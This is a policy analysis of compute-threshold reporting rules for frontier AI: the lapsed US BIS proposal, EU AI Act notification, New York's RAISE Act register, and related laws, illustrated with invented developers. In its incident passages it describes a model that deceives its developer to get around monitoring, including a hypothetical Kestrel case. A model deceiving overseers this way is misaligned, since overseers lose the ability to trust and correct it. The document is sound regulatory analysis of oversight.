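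The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company would report its current and planned training and how it protected it from attackers. It would also report who owned and held the model weights, how it guarded them, and what its red-team tests had found.

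The order's thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for biological models, 10^23 applied until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a third of that size could do the same run in three months. Nobody would have to report the smaller cluster, but the developer would still have to report the run.

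The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The government would then learn of some training runs by developers not covered by the main reporting duty.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory one-off survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent procedure in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

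Under the proposal, a "covered US person" would have to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The term would cover citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the country. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The April notice, for example, would have to include everything planned up to 15 October.

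The first email could be short, because BIS would reply with questions on the order's topics. The company then had 30 calendar days to answer. If its answers were incomplete, BIS would give it 14 days to file again, repeating this until the answers were complete. The company had seven days to answer questions meant only to clarify an earlier answer, and BIS could extend that deadline.

A company that had filed once and had nothing further to report still had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. These confirmations help officials tell a company that has stopped training large models from one that has stopped filing. But a company that had never filed did not have to confirm anything, so BIS could not have recognised a new developer that failed to file.

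BIS also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines share one data centre. Without that condition, a company could not avoid reporting by spreading linked machines over several buildings. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

Because the legal basis was a defence statute, BIS had to explain why the defence industry needed this information. It argued that military equipment and cybersecurity software would increasingly contain large AI models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and secure, and had to prepare for adversaries who used them as weapons. The statute defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons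 are fairly close to its purpose, although the reasoning looks strained for a chatbot used to write office emails.

### What companies actually filed

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025 (dates from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The BIS rule was still a proposal, so the quarterly filings it would have required never began.

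BIS stated in September that it had collected information through the January 2024 survey, and the proposal made allowance for companies that had already submitted complete answers. The Federal Register notice does not give the number of companies that responded or the contents of their answers. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

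BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. A lower bound of zero is odd eight months after a mandatory survey. BIS may have been hiding what it had learned, or companies may have reported plans but no run that had clearly passed 10^26. The second explanation fits BIS's remark that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. If so, the survey answers probably dealt mostly with plans and security measures and included few test results on models above the threshold.

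Because the reporting duty relied on an existing statute, a president could create it in three months without a vote in Congress, and the next president could remove it in a day.

### When and what to notify in the EU

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026.

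The two-week period can therefore start long before the model exists. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25. A developer with a lower estimate should keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross that threshold.

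The notice is brief. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. It need not include test results or describe how the weights are secured, both of which BIS would have asked about. Developers send the notice through EU SEND, a platform meant to keep documents confidential and prove who sent them, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use EU SEND to report serious incidents and submit the safety reports they write under the EU's voluntary code of practice.

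Article 52 applies to the model's "provider", roughly the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name. The American proposal had no such market test, so it would have covered a model that was never released. The EU rules probably don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. But the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

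The market test is hard to reconcile with early notice. A company that has reserved its chips but has not decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it is not yet a provider and so need not notify anyone. The guidelines clearly call for some notices before training ends, but do not address this argument directly.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A developer can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. The European Commission will assess whether the evidence manifestly calls the presumption of systemic risk into question, which requires more than raising a doubt.

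The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture and training data, and it also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so a model that would have been at the frontier in 2024 may fall well behind it in 2027.

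This helps models just above the threshold more than large but harmless ones. Alder's hypothetical model used 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, and if leading models use fifty times as much, Alder has a good case for leaving it out of the class. Northgate's office model used 4 × 10^26, forty times the threshold. It is no help with weapons, but it may still be among the most capable models overall, which would keep it in the class unless Northgate can show that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Northgate could not cite filters or refusals as that reason, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving a model out.

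It is harder for a developer's arguments to succeed because they must be submitted with the notice, which may be due before training starts. In that case, the developer has to forecast that an unbuilt model will be relatively weak. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and submitting arguments doesn't suspend any duties, so even a developer with a good case has to comply while it waits.

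Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission sends it a draft decision, and the developer may respond and see the case file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it notifies the developer. It can later reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or the developer's information turns out to be wrong. In both cases, the developer must bring the new facts to the Commission itself.

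### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition, the duties apply from the day the model first met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the developer. If a model doesn't trigger the presumption but is equivalent to the most advanced models in capability or impact, its developer's duties begin only when the Commission announces the designation.

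Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the criteria for judging equivalence:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or related measures such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other tests of its capabilities
- its reach in the market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the Union
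- the number of registered end users.

Several of these criteria could apply to a small model with very many customers or unusual abilities. But the Annex gives no weights, and its only number is the figure for business users. The Commission may specify the criteria further through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given this work low priority for the year. The Commission can still designate a model under the existing text, though a company contesting the decision would have plenty of room to argue about what the criteria mean.

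A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to developers of designated models. A developer whose model entered the class through the compute presumption can contest the classification only at the time of notification. This gap is odd because the meaning of "most advanced" changes over time, and the models most likely to fall behind the frontier are those that entered the class years ago.

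### Notices and the list by December 2026

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear how many notices the Commission had received by December 2026, or whether it had published the list. Its page on Article 52 describes this duty and links to the guidelines, but not to a list.

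Some large models may be legitimately missing from the Commission's records, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the market before 2 August 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is one example. A short list of notified models in late 2026 would therefore not be good evidence that developers were ignoring the law.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The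 Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office could have identified these developers from news coverage, so the requests are little evidence of whether the notices had arrived.

A notice also does not give officials access to the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement on access. Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test the model directly. An authority that wants to examine a model needs the legal power to do so or the developer's cooperation.

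### One planned run under both schemes

The two schemes differ most in when the authority first hears of a run. Suppose BIS had finalized its rule as proposed and it was still in force. Kestrel, the invented American start-up, plans to sell its model in Europe. On 10 January 2027 it reserves chips for a thirteen-week run of 2 × 10^26 operations that will start on 1 September.

| Date | What happens | EU duty | US duty under the proposal |
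|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | Kestrel reserves the chips | Two-week period starts | None |
| 15 January | Quarterly filing date | None | None, because the notice covers plans only up to 15 July |
| 24 January | | Notice due | None |
| 15 April | Quarterly filing date | | First notice due, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends questions (assumed date) | | 30-day period starts |
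| 31 May | | | Answers due |
| 15 July | Quarterly filing date | | Updated notice due |
| 1 September | Training starts | | |
| 5 September | Compute passes 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties begin | |
| 15 October | Quarterly filing date | | Updated notice due |
| 16 October | Compute passes 10^26 | | |
| 30 November | Training ends | | |
| 10 January 2028 | Kestrel releases the model | | |
| 15 January | Quarterly filing date | | Updated notice due, followed by more questions |

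The Commission learns of the run 31 weeks before it starts, and BIS learns of it about 20 weeks before. Under the American proposal, BIS always gets three to six months' warning of a run that a company plans well ahead, depending on where the start falls between filing dates.

If the law required notice only after a model had crossed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would receive it by 19 September, when the run was already under way. A duty to file at release would delay the first notice to January 2028, almost a year after the date in the table.

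Early notice gives an authority time to find testers with the right expertise and ask about security before there is a model to steal. But some notices will describe runs that companies later shrink or cancel, and test results can come only after training.

The American proposal relied on repeated filings for both early notice and test results, but its quarterly calendar could have delayed the most important results until after release. If Kestrel finished its red-team tests in December and BIS sent its next questions on 1 February 2028, the answers would be due on 2 March, seven weeks after release. BIS might have avoided this by asking sooner, but the rule did not tie any filing to the release date. A better design would require early notice of the planned run and a second filing, with the test results, a fixed number of weeks before release.

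### How filings go wrong

Kestrel could try to delay its European notice by delaying its compute forecast. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate compute before pre-training begins, which a company could read as permission to wait until the last day. If Kestrel made its formal estimate on 31 August, it might claim to have until 14 September to notify, two weeks into the run. The Commission could answer that a company would not spend over $100 million on chips without first working out how it would use them. The January contract would be good evidence of this, if the Commission knew to ask for it.

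Notifying early has little legal downside in the EU, because the extra duties begin when the model meets the condition, whatever the date of the notice. If a company delays, the main reason is therefore secrecy or disorganisation. For example, the engineers may not tell the lawyers responsible for the deadline how much compute the run used.

Training runs can also grow after they are planned. Suppose a developer called Alder settles its pre-training plan on 10 January, and its model crosses the EU threshold only during reinforcement learning. If the January plan already included the reinforcement learning, the notice is due by 24 January. If Alder adds the reinforcement learning on 1 June because early results are promising, the notice is due by 15 June. The compute is the same in both cases, but the deadline differs by almost five months depending on what Alder's managers intended. Developers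 can protect themselves by keeping a dated copy of each forecast.

Under the American proposal, a company whose plans grew just after a quarterly filing date could have finished a large training run before having to report it. Suppose a company has no plans on 15 April for a run above 10^26 operations, decides on one the following week, and carries it out between 1 June and 12 July. Its next filing is due on 15 July, three days after the run has ended. This would require a very large cluster, but BIS expected some companies to have one, since its cluster threshold describes a machine that could do 10^26 operations in a month. Requiring companies to report new plans within two weeks, as the EU does, would remove the gap and could be added to the quarterly updates.

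Partners can each assume that the other will file. In the EU, if one company has another build a model and sells it under its own name, the seller is the provider and has to notify. The builder has the compute records, so the seller needs a contract that obliges the builder to pass on its compute forecast, and any change to it, within days. For a consortium, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but says the consortium itself might be in some cases. A group of universities and companies could easily spend the two weeks allowed for notification working out which of them has to notify.

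The American proposal required whoever conducted the run to file the notice. That would have been the model's builder, which has the records, but the proposal did not specify who files when two companies conduct a run together. The cautious approach would be for both to file, since duplicate notices do little harm and an official could compare them.

European law can also move the duty to notify to a company that had no part in the training. A developer outside the EU may clearly exclude the European market when it supplies its model. If a customer then builds the model into a product and sells the product in Europe, the customer becomes the provider. It would have to report a compute total that it never measured and that the developer may refuse to reveal.

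### Cost and trade secrets

Companies can object that filings take staff away from other work, including safety work. BIS estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 333 hours each if there are 15 companies. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost each company about $50,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the cost of the chips for a single 10^26 run.

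The estimate may be too low, since it comes from the agency that wanted the rule, and a company's lawyers might spend many hours on each answer about security. But even ten times the figure would be small compared with the cost of training. The objection is stronger where a notice brings expensive duties, as in the EU, because the company must then also pay for evaluations and risk management. That is a reason to examine those duties rather than remove the notice, since without it the authority could not tell which companies they apply to.

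Trade secrets are the more serious concern. A rival who knows the size of a dense model can use its total training compute to estimate how much data it was trained on. For example, if a model has 400 billion parameters and its published total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the rival can infer that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The date of a notice is also sensitive because it can help rivals predict when the developer's next model might appear.

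The American filings would have held much more, including where companies kept their model weights and how they protected them. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A government archive describing the defences of every leading AI company would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and laws that stop officials from publishing the files would not prevent their theft. Authorities should therefore collect less in the routine notice. They can record that a company has a security plan and send inspectors to read it on site, which keeps the plan out of a central database.

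Others thought BIS was asking for too little. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. He asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of red-team results, a register of chips, and a confidential channel for employees. The employee channel would address a weakness of self-reporting, which is that the company chooses what to include. It would also need strong protection, because an anonymous report that only three engineers could have written may still identify its author.

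EU law protects filings less completely than the American statute did. Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of information that the AI Office obtains under the systemic-risk duties, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the legal text. Article 52 has no matching sentence about notices, but Article 78 probably covers them too, since it is the Act's general rule on confidentiality. The Commission must still publish the list of models with systemic risk, whereas American officials had no duty to publish anything.

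Publishing the register lets outsiders notice omissions, which only the authority could do if the register were wholly secret. If a well-known model is missing, a researcher can ask why, and a customer can ask its supplier. But if the authority had published every model's name as soon as its notice arrived, it would have revealed Kestrel's plans in January, a year before release.

The Commission could avoid most of this conflict by adding a model's name to the list on the day the model reaches the market and keeping the compute figure and the date of the notice confidential. A competitor would then learn only that the model was in the systemic-risk class, which it could already guess about a leading developer's newest model. Article 52 appears to allow this, since it requires the Commission to publish a list of models while protecting trade secrets.

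## Registering the developer

Under the European rules and the lapsed American proposal, a developer reports individual training runs or models. New York instead registers the developer. A training run above 10^26 operations brings a developer under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. If the developer also has high revenue, it files a statement about itself and renews it every two years, however many models it trains in between. California uses the same compute threshold but keeps no register.

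### Two versions of the RAISE Act

According to Mondaq, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the first text, so summaries from the winter of 2025–26 are wrong on several points that matter to developers. The table compares the original, as described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, with the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

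| | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the distillation cost at least $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Scale of harm the Act is about | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
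| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of such harm | Mostly events that have already hurt somebody |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |

The lower casualty figure slightly broadens the amended Act, but most of the other changes narrow it. Dropping the distillation rule matters most for cheap models. A company that spends $5 million copying a leading model's abilities into a small one now has no duties under the Act unless it reaches 10^26 operations some other way.

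### Who has to register

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A company can therefore come under the Act on the first day of a training run, months before the run passes that threshold. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

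Only large frontier developers have to register. The requirement covers companies that both meet the revenue test and have a frontier model, although a summary by The Paypers mentions only the revenue test. An insurer with a billion dollars in revenue but no frontier model does not have to register.

The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 counts as large from 1 January 2028, and the Act provides no grace period. Its 2027 accounts will probably not be final by then, so it would be wise to register based on estimated revenue.

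A company probably cannot wait to register until its first large run has used more than 10^26 operations. The Act bars a large developer from developing a frontier model without a statement on file, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that no frontier model exists until the total passes that figure. The argument is weak because the Act also refers to someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, a phrase that would be meaningless if such a model could exist only after training.

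### What goes into the register

The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

Ownership is the most detailed part of the disclosure statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only holders of 50% or more. A start-up therefore has to disclose its main investors, but a listed company often has no shareholder large enough to report.

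A developer must renew the statement early if a frontier model changes owners or if the information in the statement changes materially. A new 5% investor in a private company would probably count as a material change, but a new training run probably wouldn't, since the statute doesn't list training runs among the statement's contents.

The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It also charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, but the Act doesn't say what the shares are based on. If the costs were $6 million a year and six companies had registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. If the office instead split the costs in proportion to revenue, a company with 30% of the group's combined revenue would pay $1.8 million, and one with 0.6% would pay $36,000.

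### Duties after registration

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company explains how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and tests but breaks the law if it doesn't follow them, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. The main check is publicity, because the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

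When a frontier developer of any size releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in the model card they would publish anyway.

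Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to the National Law Review, though a company can agree on another schedule with the office.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't wait for a full investigation. It can amend the report later. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Infobae notes that this warning doesn't replace the report to the state.

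The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident if a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's weights but not yet used them. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

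### The supervisor and its penalties

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, is in charge. The department also supervises New York's banks, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison of AI developers to banks. In September 2026 the governor named DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Existing department staff were already working on the Act, and more recruits were due.

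DIGIT will get some scientific help from a new state research centre at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the Act doesn't change this for unreleased models.

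DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes the $1,000-a-day fine for failing to register, and it can also recover unpaid charges. A year of fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of the company's own framework. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

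The section on the Attorney General's penalties covers only large frontier developers. Kestrel, the invented start-up with revenue of $40 million, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. Private citizens can't sue over a violation.

### California, Illinois and South Korea

California's SB 53 has almost the same definitions as the amended RAISE Act, and the two laws require similar frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state doesn't collect an ownership statement or a fee, and it has no list of the companies it supervises. If a large developer never reports an incident, officials can't tell from their records whether it had none or believes the law doesn't apply to it. They could notice missing quarterly summaries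 only if they already knew that the company was large and had a frontier model.

Illinois's SB 315 largely follows California's law, and its independent audits start in 2028.

The decree that sets the 10^26 threshold under South Korea's AI Basic Act adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are. The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime, monitor for safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies above certain sizes must also appoint a representative in Korea, which gives the ministry a named contact, much as New York's register does. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), and for these duties they apply only after a company ignores an order to correct its conduct. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

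| Law | Trigger | First filing | Repeat filings | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure statement, if large | Statement every two years; internal-risk summaries every quarter | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| California, SB 53 | Same as New York | Internal-risk summary, if large | Internal-risk summaries every quarter | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
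| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California | Similar to California, with audits from 2028 | – | – |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Results of risk management | No interval in the Act | No deadline in the Act | 30 million won |

The Paypers' summary of the Illinois law gives no deadline for reporting incidents and no penalty. California and New York both have a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives in immediate danger.

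### Kestrel in three states

Suppose Kestrel starts its run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September 2027, as planned, and later sells the model in New York, California and Illinois. Sales of the model raise Kestrel's revenue from $40 million to $620 million in 2028.

| Date | What happens | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | Training starts | Kestrel becomes a frontier developer, with nothing to file | Same |
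| 10 January 2028 | Kestrel releases the model | Short transparency report | The same report will do |
| 1 January 2029 | Kestrel becomes a large frontier developer | Disclosure statement and published framework | Published framework |
| 5 March 2029, 9 a.m. | Staff find that the model has deceived them to escape monitoring, seriously enough to count as an incident | Report due by 9 a.m. on 8 March | Report due by 20 March |
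| 30 April 2029 | | Summary of internal risks for January to March due | Summaries due every three months |

Kestrel can write one framework and one transparency report for both states, largely because of the amendment, which Morrison Foerster expected to ease some of the problems of complying in several states. For incidents, Kestrel should plan around New York's 72 hours and send California its report at the same time. If Illinois follows California as closely as The Paypers suggests, most of the same documents will work there too, but Kestrel will also need an auditor.

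Neither New York nor California receives any of the filings in the table before the model is on sale, whereas the European Commission would have known about the training run before it began.

### What registration gains and loses

A register of companies gives officials a continuous relationship with each developer. If they hear a rumour of an incident, they can call any of the company's three registered contacts without working out which subsidiary trained which model. Registering companies also takes much less paperwork than registering each model. A developer that trains twelve models above the EU threshold in two years must send the Commission twelve notices, while New York requires only one statement over that period if the company's details stay the same.

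But the New York law doesn't go as far in regulating companies as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Its framework, transparency and incident duties apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover a registered company's smaller models, even if one of those is its most capable. This matters in practice if, as Anthropic says, most of its 2026 models are below 10^26. Legislators could fix this by applying the duties to every general-purpose model a registered company develops.

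The bigger loss is early warning. When a large company first trains a frontier model, DIGIT learns from its registration that a run is starting or has started. After that, the company can begin a run ten times larger without telling anyone. The quarterly summaries may mention a new model that staff are already using, but they can arrive too late to affect its release. If a large developer finishes training on 30 November, assesses the model for internal use in December and releases it on 10 January, its summary is due on 30 January, twenty days after the release.

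DIGIT may be able to fix this without new legislation. The Act lets it decide what information the disclosure statement must contain and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could, for instance, require registered companies to give 60 days' notice of any run above 10^26 operations. A company might object in court that the legislature could have required such notice and chose not to, but the wording of the Act looks broad enough to allow the requirement. One extra notice per large run would be little work, so most of the savings in paperwork would remain.

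### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A president can't do either by executive order alone. On 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Mondaq). Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Such challenges don't void a state law unless they succeed in court, so companies still have to prepare for New York's January deadline.

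The first argument for preemption is duplication. A developer that trains a model once and sells it everywhere faces a 72-hour deadline in one state, a 15-day deadline in another and an auditor in a third. Suppose all fifty states copied New York's register and each filing cost $50,000, the amount implied by the Commerce Department's estimate for its own survey. A company would then spend $2.5 million on each round of filings, plus fifty sets of fees. The filings would be a nuisance, but $2.5 million is under 4% of the roughly $70 million that the chips for a single 10^26 run cost.

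State laws so far mostly require disclosure, and a company can obey all of them by meeting the strictest deadline. A better argument for a national rule is that a state might later require its own approval before release. That could hold up a model for the whole country, since few developers would want to launch without New York or California. Federal officials also have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which state offices generally lack.

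Opponents of preemption reply that there is no federal law to replace the state laws. The current federal scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. If Congress overrode the state laws now without replacing them, no American authority would have a legal right to the quarterly summaries or incident reports they require. State laws can also be useful experiments. In a few years, there should be some evidence on whether Illinois's audits find problems that New York's self-reporting misses.

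Much of the dispute is about whether a federal law should be a floor, which lets states add stricter duties, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A ceiling would leave companies with one regime instead of several, but a weak federal law would then override stronger state ones. The late-November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act moved towards a floor.

New York's Act already contains a way to reduce duplication. DIGIT may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's incident duty, provided it sends DIGIT a copy of each report. California's law has a similar clause. Neither clause extends to frameworks or internal-risk summaries, and New York's doesn't cover registration, but legislators could widen them. Widening them would spare companies most of the double filing, and it would be safer than a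 ceiling if federal policy changed again. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the state's standard, and the state's reporting duty would then apply again.

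## Designing a required red-team exercise

Once an authority learns of a large model through a filing, someone has to test it, but few compute-threshold rules specify how.

### What the rules demand

The revoked Executive Order 14110 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws could range from discriminatory answers to risks of misuse. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies above the threshold had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The interim rule did not require companies to run these tests.

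Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't specify which harms to test for, how long to test, or who should do it.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive evidence, and a company that doesn't sign must comply in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

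Even the Code lists red teaming as only one possible method, along with benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. But signatories must do some open-ended testing, and the more their case for release depends on their safeguards, the more thoroughly they must attack them.

California and New York mostly require large developers to describe and carry out tests they choose themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that California's law has companies design the practices and disclose their evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check the claims. A company with a weak test can comply by describing it honestly, though officials can at least compare it with what competitors do.

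### The federal order of June 2026

The current federal scheme, Executive Order 14409, creates a voluntary test for developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

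Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early partly to help improve the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the partners' access, so the public may wait longer. Press accounts, including Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), often describe the 30 days as coming before release in general.

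The administration finished the framework in early August, and the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

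Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train on them and adversaries could learn what American agencies worry about. Keeping the criteria that trigger the exercise secret is harder to defend. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export-control rules have long used public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes the same for AI, with a public compute or capability screen and classified red-team benchmarks. A new developer would then know when to contact the government, whereas under the present scheme it has to guess that its model might qualify and then ask.

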